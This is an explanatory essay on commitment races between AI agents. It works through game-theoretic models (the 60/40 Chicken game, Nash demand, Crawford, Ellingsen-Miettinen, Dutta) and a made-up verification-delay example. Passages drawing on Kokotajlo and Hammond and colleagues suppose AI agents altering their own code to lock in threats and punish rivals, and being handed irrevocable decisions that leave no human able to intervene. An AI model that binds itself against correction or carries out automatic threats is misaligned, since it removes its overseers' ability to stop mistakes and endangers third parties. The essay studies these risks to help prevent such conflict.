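# Commitment and Verification Delay in Bargaining Between AI Agents

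## The bargaining game and what it means to commit

When two parties bargain over something they both want, either can try to get more of it by binding itself in advance. If a buyer truly cannot go above a certain price, the seller must take that price or lose the sale. Economists have studied this tactic since the 1950s, mostly in wage talks, sales and disputes between states. AI safety researchers began studying it later, partly because AI agents may be able to bind themselves in ways people cannot, and partly because the tactic harms both sides when both use it at once.

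A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, gives an example in which two AIs contest a resource. Each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of it. When one AI does this, the other needs time to verify it and may do the same in the meantime. If it does, both successors demand 60% and neither can settle for less.

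Suppose that at noon agent A sets its successor to refuse anything under 60%. The 60% is A's *demand*, and the restriction on what the successor may later accept is a *commitment*. Once A can no longer withdraw the commitment, A has *locked it in*. The commitment is *credible* to agent B if B has good reason to believe that the successor will carry it out. B needs evidence for this, such as the successor's instructions and some way of checking that the successor follows them. If B finishes checking at 12:10, the *verification delay* is ten minutes. If B locks in a demand of its own at 12:05, it does so before it has verified A's commitment. If B's demand is also 60%, the result is *conflict*, in which both agents hold to incompatible demands and both get a bad result.

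*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) defines a time T as the point when both agents first know which program each has committed to. A program is a procedure, fixed in advance, that reads information about the other agent's procedure and returns a demand or an action. Before T, the agents can make commitments, open or close the channels through which they would learn of each other's commitments, or prepare. After T, they report their demands and either split the resource or do whatever each had planned in case bargaining failed.

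The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that it would be enough for A to promise to back down if B turns out to have also locked in 60%. If B knows that A will retreat on seeing a high demand, B has an incentive to make one. A can foresee this, so it may prefer a demand it can't back down from.

### The 60/40 game

Suppose two agents, A and B, are dividing 100 units of computing capacity, and each locks in a demand of either 60 or 40 without seeing the other's. If both demand 60, the total is 120, so they end in conflict and get nothing. If one demands 60 and the other 40, each gets what it demanded. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20 units equally and each gets 50. The table lists A's units first.

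| | B demands 60 | B demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 60** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **A demands 40** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

Game theorists call this structure Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses. Demanding 60 corresponds to driving on. If the other agent will demand 60, it is better to demand 40, which at least yields 40 units. If the other will demand 40, demanding 60 yields 60 units, compared with 50 for also demanding 40. Each agent therefore wants to make the opposite demand from the other, but neither can see what the other is demanding.

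An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. The game has two unequal equilibria. In one, A takes 60 and B takes 40, and in the other the amounts are reversed. The rules favour neither, so an agent that must choose without seeing the other's choice cannot tell which one to play.

There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which both agents randomise with the same odds. Suppose B demands 60 with probability p. If A demands 60, it gets 60 only when B demands 40, for an average of 60(1 − p). If A demands 40, it averages 40p + 50(1 − p). A is willing to randomise only when these two averages are equal, which happens at p = 0.2. So each agent demands 60 one time in five. Both demand 60 in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of encounters, and each agent averages 48 units. This is 2 units less than an even split, because a 4% chance of wasting 100 units loses the two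 agents 4 units between them on average.

Connell and Rasmusen, in *Splitting a Pie*, solve the game for any such pair of demands. Write the low demand as a share *a* of the whole, below one half, and the high demand as 1 − *a*. In the symmetric equilibrium each agent makes the low demand with probability 2*a*, conflict occurs with probability (1 − 2*a*)², and each agent averages 2*a*(1 − *a*) of the resource. Putting in a few values shows how quickly things get worse as the high demand grows:

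| Possible demands | Chance that an agent makes the high demand | Chance of conflict | Average units per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or 40 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 70 or 30 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 90 or 10 | 80% | 64% | 18 |
| 100 or 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

This is because conceding to a high demand yields so little in the lower rows that an agent will refrain from insisting only if the other is very likely to insist. In equilibrium, the other agent is very likely to do so.

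The 4% risk of conflict holds only if each agent correctly estimates the chance that the other demands 60, so it is not a forecast. Suppose A and B each put that chance at 10% when it should be 20%. Demanding 60 then looks better to both (54 units on average against 49), so both always do it, and a fairly small error in belief raises the risk from 4% to 100%. DiGiovanni's model deliberately does not assume that agents have well-calibrated beliefs about each other's commitments before T, or that they settle on an equilibrium. This example suggests why those assumptions matter so much.

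### Nash's demand game

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) proposed two approaches to a theory of bargaining. One states general properties that a solution should have and deduces the settlement from them. The other models the negotiation as a game in which each player chooses separately. In the Nash demand game, which takes the second approach, each agent can name any demand from 0 to 100 instead of choosing between only two. Each agent gets what it named if the demands total 100 or less, and both get nothing if they total more.

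Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is an equilibrium of this game, including an even split and a 99-to-1 split. If one agent demands 73 and the other demands 27, for example, neither can gain by changing its demand alone. An agent that asked for more would push the total above 100 and get nothing, and one that asked for less would get less.

The pair in which both agents demand all 100 units is also an equilibrium. Both get nothing, but neither can gain by changing only its own demand, because the other's demand leaves nothing to claim. No other pair of fixed, incompatible demands is an equilibrium. If one agent demands 95, for example, the other can get 5 units by lowering its demand to 5.

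Nash's rule wastes whatever neither agent demands. Under it, two demands of 40 would give each agent only 40 units. Each agent in the 60/40 game would then have to demand 60 a third of the time for both demands to yield the same on average, and conflict would occur in about 11% of encounters. Connell and Rasmusen think it more natural to divide the whole resource in proportion to the demands, since negotiators who have reached agreement would be unlikely to waste part of it. Two demands of 40 then bring each agent 50 units, as in the table above.

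### How giving up options can win a larger share

The game has so many equilibria that it does not by itself determine what an agent should demand. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) starts from this problem. Whatever split two parties agree on, at least one of them would have accepted less rather than lose the deal, and the other knows it. Schelling looked to tactics for the answer and argued that, paradoxically, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

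His example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The buyer can say that $16,000 is his limit, but the seller knows it isn't. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. Once the seller sees the bet, he must choose between selling for $16,000 and not selling. The $5,000 is a *revocation cost*, the amount the buyer must pay to back down from his commitment, and it works because it is large enough that he never will.

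The same thing happens in the 60/40 game if A locks in a demand of 60 and B learns of it in time. B can take only 40 or nothing, so B takes 40. Schelling described this using the "last clear chance" doctrine from accident law, which concerns the party who could still have prevented an accident when the other no longer could. In bargaining, committing to a demand leaves the other side with the last chance to avoid ending without a deal.

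Schelling added that a commitment gains the buyer nothing if the seller cannot see or understand it, and the buyer still loses his flexibility. A contractual bet with a third party is also weaker than it looks, because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it. This second weakness seems to apply quite directly to AI agents. If a developer can still retrain the successor that A has bound to 60%, B can approach the developer, and the commitment is only as firm as the developer's refusal to retrain the successor.

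He also saw how the tactic could fail. In his example, a culture treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. When two people bargain face to face, the first to attach those words to an offer wins. If they bargain by letter, the oath binds each writer on signing, but the other learns of it only when the letter arrives. They might both sign before either letter arrives. Each meant to leave the other the last clear chance to agree, but both are already bound, so there is no sale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's example, seventy years later, has the same structure, with an inspection of a successor's instructions in place of the post.

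### Two things that "commitment problem" can mean

In political science, "commitment problem" usually refers to almost the opposite trouble, an inability to commit. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why rational states ever fight, given that war is costly and some settlement would leave both better off. Part of his answer is that states may be unable to bind themselves to the settlement. He compares them to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot, so they may not get peace.

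Fearon makes this precise for states that gain by striking first. Suppose a state wins a war with probability 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.3 if the other side does, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the disputed prize by fighting. Attacking first is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the prize to either state. A peaceful division would have to give each state at least 0.6 to keep both from attacking, which adds up to more than the whole prize. Both states would still prefer some divisions to war, such as half each, but neither can be trusted to keep to them. Shifts in power create a similar problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot commit to not pressing its advantage later, so a declining rival may attack while it still can.

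Fearon's states lack a way to make binding promises. The two AIs with their 60% successors have one, but they used it too soon, before either knew what the other had done. A stronger way to commit would not help them, though it would save the gunslingers.

The same technology could serve in both situations. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that AIs able to make *conditional commitments*, whose content depends on what the other agent has committed to, could solve a Prisoner's Dilemma, the game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both would do better if neither did. Each AI would commit to cooperate if and only if the other had committed to the same policy. The organisation therefore wants cooperative kinds of commitment, such as safe Pareto improvements, to develop before other kinds. Safe Pareto improvements are changes to how agents bargain that leave no agent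 worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained.

### What AI agents might contest, and how they might bind themselves

DiGiovanni uses "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources. In his examples, AI agents might negotiate legal settlements, the allocation of computing power among several stakeholders, or payment for their own labour. Two agents might also jointly train a successor and disagree about its model specification, the document that sets out how the successor should behave.

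As a means of commitment, the Center on Long-Term Risk mentions subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. DiGiovanni adds interpretability tools, which are methods for examining what happens inside a trained model, and delegating later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular theory of rational choice. The fullest survey is Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, where "multipolar" means that there are several powerful AI systems and none controls the rest. Leskelä finds potentially serious drawbacks in every method she considers.

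Early writing on AI safety often assumed that agents would read each other's source code. Leskelä doubts that this would work for systems built by current methods, which may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. Even a perfectly legible agent might have changed something in its surroundings before letting others inspect it. Agents that cannot read each other could instead pool resources to build an arbitrator, a system with far more computing power than any of them, to judge whether a commitment is sincere. This could be very expensive. Nobody knows how large the arbitrator's advantage would have to be, but it might need to be large, since researchers still mostly fail to understand even a worm with 302 neurons.

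Agents could also rely on existing partial trust. If A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because of their history, A and C can deal through B. Reputation gives an agent a reason to keep its word when others will hear about it. But Leskelä thinks reputation is unreliable when stakes keep rising, because an agent may behave well in small matters and then break its word when the prize is so large that few future dealings remain to protect.

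The 60% successor is an example of what economists call strategic delegation, in which a principal sends an agent whose incentives differ from its own. A manager whose only task is to keep a firm in its market will fight a new competitor that the owner might have tolerated, and the competitor knows it. Schelling noted the value of sending a representative whose instructions are visibly hard to change. The weakness with AI is that the delegate may be as opaque as the agent that sent it. Leskelä suggests training a delegate for a single negotiation, with the training open to the other side, though she is unsure how far anyone can separate one negotiation from the enforcement of its result.

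Another way to commit is to use a simple automatic device. The Soviet Union is thought to have built systems that could launch a nuclear retaliation on sensor readings alone, with minimal human intervention. Such a mechanism can be easy to verify because it does so little, but its simplicity also means that it handles unexpected situations badly and cannot represent a complicated contract.

That last limitation bears on the 60/40 game. Leskelä expects cooperative commitments to be generally easier to make credible than threats, because verification often takes effort from both sides and the target of a threat can refuse to take part. She makes an exception for crude mechanisms, which suit destructive threats well. A flat demand for 60% is a very crude commitment, while a policy that reads the other agent's policy and adjusts to it is much harder to build and verify. If that difference holds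 for real systems, AI agents could become able to commit to incompatible demands some time before they can make the conditional commitments that might prevent the conflict.

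## The case that agents will rush to commit and collide

An agent that can lock in a demand could wait to find out what the other agent has done before deciding. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that some agents will find they lose too much by waiting, and may lock in demands before thinking them through.

### Why an agent would hurry

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such an agent ignores how its options came about, so if someone has maliciously removed the good ones, it picks the best of what is left. He calls these agents "cowards" because they usually give in to threats they believe, and "bullies" because they will threaten anyone they expect to yield without retaliating.

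Suppose both agents in the 60/40 game are of this kind. Each knows that the other will settle for 40 if it learns in time of a locked-in demand for 60, so each would like to lock in first. While either agent is studying the other or working out a sensible demand, the other may commit. So both commit sooner than is good for them, and know less when they do. This is a *commitment race*. Kokotajlo compares it to the centipede game, in which two players take turns at a growing pot and either can end the game by taking the larger part. Both would gain from letting the pot grow for a while, but each does better by stopping one turn before the other.

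The usual reason for not giving in to a bully is that giving in invites more bullying. Kokotajlo grants that this reason is usually strong enough in ordinary life. Even a coldly calculating child will keep his lunch money if handing it over means losing it every day. But Kokotajlo thinks the reason can fail when a single encounter matters enormously or when reputation counts for little. Even when reputation does count, he adds, it may not prevent exploitation, because repeated games can have very unequal equilibria in which whoever committed first still does best.

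Being first in this race depends on which commitments an agent knows about when it makes its own choice, rather than on clock time, and it might know about a commitment by predicting it. This gives the agent a reason to become *updateless*, which means acting on the policy it would have chosen before it learned what it now knows. Learning of the other agent's commitments then no longer changes what it does. Kokotajlo compares this to making many commitments at once. But no real agent has worked out all the consequences of what it knows, so it has to decide how long to think about game theory before becoming updateless. Kokotajlo believes the pressure to cut this thinking short is greatest in acausal bargaining, where agents that may never communicate bargain by predicting each other's reasoning. There the others respond to the agent's thoughts themselves, and it cannot bluff.

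### Two ideas of a fair split

Agents can collide without being greedy. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and commitment races, then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. But they define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their earlier choices force them into all-out war.

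The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both respectable definitions of a fair settlement. The Nash solution picks the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. They often agree, but they differ if, for example, A can use all 100 units of computing capacity and B can use at most 50. The product of the gains is largest at 50 each, so the Nash solution gives each side 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 67 and B 33, because the most A could get is twice the most B could get.

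If A holds the Kalai-Smorodinsky view and B the Nash view, A asks for 67 and thinks this fair, while B asks for 50 and regards any demand from A above 50 as bullying. Their demands add up to 117, but there are only 100 units to divide. If each had held the other's view, A would have asked for 50 and B for 33, leaving 17 units unclaimed. Whether they fight therefore depends on which agent adopted which definition of fairness, perhaps long before either knew the other existed.

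Both commitments in the story are defensive, and both agents had thought about commitment races before committing. A little thought about the problem may be enough to make an agent want protection, but not enough for it to realize that other agents will draw the line elsewhere.

### Objections that Kokotajlo considers

Kokotajlo argues that even a capable agent could fail to foresee the disaster and make a better commitment. The agent has to decide when to stop thinking, and its wish to influence others makes it stop sooner. When it commits, it may be less wise than people who have examined the problem at leisure, and even if it is wiser, it could make mistakes that nobody has anticipated. This argument holds only if the agent believes that others are still learning about it and will adapt to what they find. An agent that expects to meet only opponents who have already locked in their demands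 gains nothing by hurrying, because it cannot influence them.

People make threats and fight costly fights fairly rarely, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI agents might differ. An AI might be able to bind itself to a lifelong vow just by altering its code, which most people could not do if they tried, and others might believe its vow more readily than a person's. Some AI bullies could be hard to retaliate against. Concern for reputation may also restrain AIs less, partly because their threats can be more devastating, and partly because an agent may doubt that there are other powerful agents around to take advantage of it if it looks weak. Kokotajlo also wants AIs to threaten and fight less than people do, since people still do both, especially where no authority stands over them.

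He offers his own experience as an example of how people are protected. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to that resolution.

The claim about credibility is the least certain of these points, because Leskelä doubts that AI systems will be able to read one another. But the situation is not obviously safer if they are hard to read, because A may alter its code anyway and B may find out too late.

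The last objection Kokotajlo answers is that an AI foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for other now-or-never arguments, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes this is right but does not want to count on it. A better answer comes from the economic models below, in which trying to commit is an agent's best choice given what the other agent will do.

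He described his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, wrote that he wasn't certain the problem was a big one, and denied that disastrous commitments were the default outcome. But he was concerned about the stakes. He thought an AI with good values that gets into fights with agents of every other kind could leave people wishing they had built an AI that cared only about making paperclips. He added a note in September 2020 ranking the problem among the most important things to be thinking about.

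### Rigid and mistaken commitments

Kokotajlo assumes that AI agents will be able to bind themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) supports this assumption, arguing that developers will want to build agents with this ability because it is so useful for cooperation. For instance, an AI that could credibly commit to erasing private information after seeing it would be easier to trust than a person, who cannot forget at will. But the same ability makes threats credible, which is why the report calls it "dual-use".

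Hammond and colleagues are particularly worried about commitments that turn out to be rigid or mistaken. If an AI will carry out a threat automatically, no person is left to notice a false alarm, such as an error in a nuclear submarine's warning system. Someone with the power to intervene could prevent such a mistake, but the threat may be credible only to the extent that nobody can intervene. Anyone who wants others to believe the threat therefore has an incentive to hand the decision to an AI and give up the means of stopping it. Hammond and colleagues think the danger could be even greater if other actors are making incompatible commitments, and cite Kokotajlo's commitment races. In a large network of agents, a few commitments might also trigger others and do far more damage than any of them would alone.

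People may not intervene even when they can. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. Its operators had one minute to override it, and decided to trust it. Nobody was bargaining, so the case is not evidence that agents will race to commit, but it does suggest that a short period for cancelling a commitment gives less protection than one might expect.

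### Bargainers who do not know what backing down will cost

Haste plays a large part in Kokotajlo's account, but agents in the economic models collide without it. Crawford built the first formal model of Schelling's tactics in 1982, and Dutta (2011) restates the model in simplified form in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*.

Two bargainers announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each must either stick to its own or back down and accept what the other has offered. If both stick, the result is conflict. Backing down carries a revocation cost. Each bargainer learns its own cost only after making its demand, and does not learn the other's. Similarly, a politician who takes a public stand may not know until later how angrily supporters would react to a retreat.

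Crawford found that some risk of conflict is unavoidable when backing down has a low probability of a high cost, although one might expect conflict to be most likely when a high cost is probable. An example using Dutta's rules shows why. Suppose that each agent has a 10% chance that backing down will cost it more than the whole 100 units, and that otherwise backing down costs nothing. If both back down, they split the difference between their demands. Suppose also that B demands 50, and A is deciding whether to demand 50 or 55.

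| What happens after A demands 55 and B demands 50 | Chance | A gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither can afford to back down | 1% | 0 |
| Only B backs down | 9% | 55 |
| Only A backs down | 9% | 50 |
| Both back down | 81% | 52.5 |

A averages about 52 units, 2 more than it would get by demanding 50, so the even split is not an equilibrium. Asking for a little extra usually works and leads to disaster only one time in a hundred. Dutta shows that every other compatible pair of demands fails in a similar way as long as the chance of a high cost is below one half, so every equilibrium of the game carries some risk of conflict.

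When the chance *q* of a high cost is above one half, agreement is possible, but the agents may still fail to reach it. For any *q*, Dutta finds an equilibrium in which both agents judge the odds correctly, yet each demands a share of (1 + *q*)/2 and conflict occurs with probability *q*². If *q* is 40%, each demands 70 units and conflict occurs 16% of the time. If *q* is 90%, each demands 95 units and conflict occurs 81% of the time.

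### Commitments that might fail

In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) obtain a stronger result by changing how commitment works. In their model, an agent incurs a small cost *c* to attempt a commitment, and the attempt succeeds with probability *q*. They then apply iterated strict dominance, in which they discard any choice that is worse than another whatever the other agent does, and repeat with the choices that remain.

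If commitment attempts never fail, three outcomes survive. One agent gets everything in two of them, and the third has a high probability of conflict. If attempts can fail, only one outcome survives, and it leads to conflict with probability *q*². The results are much the same when commitment is free, but the argument then needs a slightly weaker form of dominance.

A simplified version of the model shows where this comes from. Two agents, A and B, divide a resource worth 1, and each may try to commit to demanding all of it. If neither is committed, they split it equally. If only one succeeds in committing, that agent gets everything, and if both succeed, both get nothing. The table gives A's average payoff, then B's, when an attempt reduces that agent's payoff by 0.01 and succeeds 90% of the time.

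| | B tries | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A tries** | 0.085, 0.085 | 0.94, 0.05 |
| **A refrains** | 0.05, 0.94 | 0.50, 0.50 |

Each agent does better by trying, whichever choice the other makes, so both try. Each then averages 0.085, when it could have had 0.50 if neither had tried. The game has changed from Chicken to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

A can benefit from trying to commit even when it expects B to try. If B's attempt succeeds, A gets nothing whether or not it has committed, so A loses only *c* by trying. If B's attempt fails, which has probability 1 − *q*, A takes the whole resource instead of half if its own attempt succeeds. Trying therefore gains A an average of *q*(1 − *q*)/2 before subtracting *c*. If B refrains, the average gain is larger, at *q*/2. Trying is therefore the better choice whatever B does, as long as *c* is below *q*(1 − *q*)/2. At *q* = 0.9 this limit is 0.045,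 and when both agents try, conflict occurs 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time.

If commitments never fail and A is sure that B will try to commit, A has no hope of catching B uncommitted, so it does better to stay out and save the cost. One agent can then take everything without conflict while the other gives way. There is also a symmetric equilibrium in which each agent tries with probability 1 − 2*c*, where *c* is the cost of trying. At a cost of 0.01, each tries 98% of the time, and about 96% of encounters end in conflict. Commitments that never fail can therefore still lead to conflict, but they give an agent a reason to give way when it expects the other to commit. A small chance that the other's commitment will fail removes that reason, so both agents try to commit.

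The limit on cost and the chance of conflict vary with *q* as follows:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Trying is better whatever the other does if it costs less than | Chance of conflict | Average share for each agent, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.125 | 25% | 0.375 |
| 70% | 0.105 | 49% | 0.255 |
| 90% | 0.045 | 81% | 0.095 |
| 99% | 0.005 | 98% | 0.010 |

This is the strongest formal support for the pessimistic view. The 4% risk in the 60/40 game depended on accurate beliefs, but in the table above, trying to commit is better for A whatever A believes about B. Smarter agents would therefore not escape the problem by predicting each other more accurately. In a related paper, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) conclude that the parties cannot reach an efficient compromise even when they are free to pay each other, and that the only real alternative to costly conflict is for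 one side to have nearly all the authority.

According to Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, the result depends on commitments that are irreversible, can be attempted only before negotiation, have a fairly small cost, and may fail. In their own model, commitments lapse after each round and the parties agree immediately.

The size of the demand also matters. A had nothing to lose by trying to commit because B was demanding everything. In the 60/40 game, A would risk the 40 units it could get by giving way. Even if attempts at commitment were free, trying for 60 would be the better choice regardless of what the other agent did only if attempts succeeded less than a fifth of the time. Conflict would then occur in fewer than 4% of encounters. The agents have to make extreme demands for the conflict rate to reach 81%.

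### Whether extreme demands would pay

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, both agents demand everything. Asking for more doesn't make an agent less likely to succeed in committing, and if the other agent is demanding the whole resource, there is nothing to gain by asking for less. Dutta questions the assumption that the size of a demand doesn't affect the chance of commitment. In his model, an agent is committed only if it sees what backing down would cost and then chooses to stick to its demand, and an extreme demand changes what the other agent will choose. If A demands 95 out of 100, B gets at most 5 by giving in, so even a small cost of backing down is enough to make B stick.

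In an earlier draft, Dutta makes a further objection. He can easily imagine devices that force a bargainer to stick to its demand, but he sees no clear reason why a device would, with some fixed probability, force a bargainer to back down whatever the other one does. If both were free and A saw B backing down, A would want to stick to its demand.

*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) gives an example of how a commitment might fail. A country enters climate talks insisting that each country should cut emissions in proportion to its emissions per person. New evidence shows that its own emissions per person are much higher than it thought. This removes the justification for its position, so its commitment fails for a reason unrelated to the other side's demand. A bug in a successor's training might have the same effect on an AI agent's commitment.

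To study the case where success does depend on demands, Dutta lets revocation costs take any value from zero to more than the whole resource. The agents still don't know the costs when they make their demands, but this time both agents learn both costs, with a very small error, before deciding whether to stick to those demands. Dutta thinks this fits many public disputes. In India, the campaigner Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible demands over an anti-corruption bill when nobody knew which side the public would take. Polls and rallies soon showed huge support for Hazare, which made retreat much more costly for him than for the government, and the government backed down.

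Suppose A demands 80 units and B demands 60, and it then turns out that either agent would incur a penalty of 30 for backing down. B would receive 20 and lose 30 by backing down, so B holds firm. A would receive 40 and lose 30, which is better than nothing, so A backs down. If the penalty is only 10, either agent would gain by backing down. But each is slightly unsure what the other has observed, and this doubt again leads A to back down, because A would have more left afterward than B would. If the penalty is above 40, neither backs down. A's higher demand therefore either brings conflict or makes A the one to back down. In any incompatible pair of demands, at least one agent would then rather have asked for less.

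Dutta proves that when both agents face the same uncertain cost, no equilibrium involves conflict. If their costs are independent, conflict still cannot occur provided that high costs are likely enough, meaning that a cost is at least as likely to exceed any given level as it would be if all values were equally likely. The even split is an equilibrium in that case. These results depend on small observation errors as well as the range of possible costs, and Dutta gives an example in which conflict returns when the errors are removed.

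He also finds that conflict returns if the revocation cost can only be zero or prohibitive, even when both agents are certain to face the same cost. Dutta's more hopeful results may apply to AI agents if the cost can take intermediate values, as it would if A could pay to have its successor retrained or would lose some reputation by retreating. An agent that binds itself by altering its own code, as Kokotajlo imagines, seems closer to the case in which it can either back down freely or not at all. Dutta's agents must also learn each other's costs before it is too late to give in, and a verification delay could prevent this.

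A more recent model, in Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, also makes an agent's ability to commit depend on the demands. In this model, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. The outcome between strangers is less clear, and Kokotajlo's two AIs are strangers when they meet.

### More than two parties

All of these models have two bargainers, but the number of bargainers matters. Miettinen and Vanberg study larger groups that negotiate in rounds. At the start of a round, each party can try to commit to rejecting any proposal that gives it less than some threshold. Each attempt succeeds with the same probability. A randomly chosen party then makes a proposal and is released from its own commitment. If the proposal fails, everyone starts again in the next round with new commitments. Conflict in this model causes costly delay,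 whereas in the earlier models it caused a permanent loss.

Suppose that three parties must agree unanimously on how to divide 100 units, that commitments succeed 80% of the time, and that each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10%. In one equilibrium, each party tries to commit to accepting no less than about 49 units. A deal is then possible only if at least one of the two responders has failed to commit, which happens in 36% of rounds. Each party averages 28 units, compared with 33 if they had agreed at once. A party would not gain by asking for less, because if the other responder is committed to 49, the most the proposer would offer the party is worth no more to it than waiting for the next round.

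An equilibrium like this exists for any probability of success. An efficient equilibrium can also exist, in which the two responders commit to 35 each and leave 30 for the proposer. A responder who raised its threshold to 40 would gain 5 units if the other's commitment failed and lose 5 if it succeeded. The efficient equilibrium therefore exists only if commitments succeed at least half the time. As in Crawford's model, unreliable commitments make some conflict unavoidable.

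Larger groups reach deals less often. In the most aggressive equilibrium, a deal requires that at most one responder's commitment succeeds. If each commitment succeeds half the time, three parties reach a deal in 75% of rounds and ten parties in about 2%.

This changes if the group can decide without everyone's consent. When any two of three parties can make a deal, the other two leave out a party committed to a high demand. Each party therefore has a reason to undercut its rivals slightly so as to be included, and demands fall until nobody commits to more than it could get by waiting. The parties then agree immediately. Miettinen and Vanberg find that this holds for any rule short of unanimity, including one that requires all parties but one to agree.

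Two agents dividing a resource always need unanimity, because neither can make a deal without the other. Adding a third agent would help if A could respond to B's demand for 60% by dealing with the third agent instead, leaving B out. This works only if the two that agree can make the one left out accept the result. Council members can generally impose a decision on a colleague they have outvoted, but two AI agents may not be able to impose one on a third that is ready to fight for its share.

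## How delayed or unclear verification produces conflict

Most of the bargainers in the economic models above try to commit at the same moment, but two AI agents seldom would. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, one AI will almost certainly lock in its demand for 60% first, but the other may find out too late to settle for 40%.

Suppose again that A locks in 60 at noon and that B needs until 12:10 to verify this. Before 12:10, B has no information about what A did, so B's actions can't depend on it. At 12:05, B is therefore still playing the 60/40 game. Game theorists call two moves simultaneous if neither player can observe the other's move before choosing, even if they move at different times. A's head start would be worth 60 units if B could see it, but it is worth nothing for the first ten minutes because B can't.

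### How the risk depends on the length of the delay

In a made-up example, much simpler than any real negotiation, two agents play the 60/40 game over 100 minutes. Each gets one chance to lock in a demand of 60, at a random moment in that period, and each needs ten minutes to verify what the other has locked in.

Before the period starts, each agent picks one of two policies. An agent that *races* commits to demanding 60 when its chance comes, unless it has already verified that the other agent has committed to 60, in which case it takes 40. An agent that *holds back* demands 40 whatever happens.

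If both race, they collide whenever their chances come less than ten minutes apart. If the delay is a fraction *d* of the whole period, two random moments in the period are at least *d* apart with probability (1 − *d*)², so two racing agents collide with probability *b* = 1 − (1 − *d*)². Here the ten-minute delay makes *d* = 0.1, so *b* = 1 − 0.81, or 19%. When they don't collide, one gets 60 and the other gets 40. Each is equally likely to get the 60, so each averages 50 in those cases.

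| | B races | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | 50(1 − *b*) each | 60, 40 |
| **A holds back** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

At *b* = 19%, an agent whose opponent races gets 40.5 units on average by racing and 40 by holding back. If the opponent holds back, the agent gets 60 by racing and 50 by holding back. So as long as *b* is below 20%, each agent does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both agents then race, and conflict occurs with probability *b*.

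With a delay of 20 minutes, *b* rises to 36%. Racing against a racing opponent now averages only 32 units, which is less than the 40 from holding back, and the game is Chicken again. In the symmetric equilibrium each agent races with probability 0.2/*b*, which makes the two policies pay equally well. Conflict requires both to race and then to collide, so its probability is (0.2/*b*)² × *b*, or 0.04/*b*. (As in the original game, there are also two unequal equilibria, in which one agent always races and the other always holds back.)

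| Verification delay | Chance that two racing agents collide | How often each agent races in equilibrium | Conflict in equilibrium | Average units per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50 |
| 5 minutes | 10% | 100% | 10% | 45 |
| 10 minutes | 19% | 100% | 19% | 40.5 |
| 20 minutes | 36% | 56% | 11% | 44 |
| 50 minutes | 75% | 27% | 5% | 47 |
| 100 minutes | 100% | 20% | 4% | 48 |

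Conflict peaks at 20%, when the delay is a little under 11 minutes (*d* ≈ 0.106). Each agent then averages 40 units, no more than it would get by giving way every time. Longer delays make the agents more cautious and conflict rarer, but conflict disappears only when there is no delay. In the last row, neither agent can see anything in time, so the figures match those of the original 60/40 game. Ellingsen and Miettinen's agents, who try to commit at the same moment, are in the same position, though they demand everything.

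Faster verification could therefore do harm. Cutting the delay from 50 minutes to 10 would raise the risk of conflict from 5% to 19%. But this assumes the agents are in equilibrium, with each correctly estimating how often the other races. If they race regardless, perhaps because they are in the kind of hurry Kokotajlo describes, the risk is the one in the second column, which rises with the delay. It would be 75% at 50 minutes, and any cut in the delay would lower it.

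The peak also depends on how much agents lose in conflict. In the table, agents in conflict get nothing. If each also lost 50 units that it already had, racing would stop being the better choice against a racing opponent once *b* reached 0.1, at a delay of about five minutes, and conflict would never exceed 10%. Larger demands raise the peak. If the agents choose between demands of 90 and 10, giving way is worth so little that both race until the delay reaches 55 minutes, and by then conflict occurs 80% of the time.

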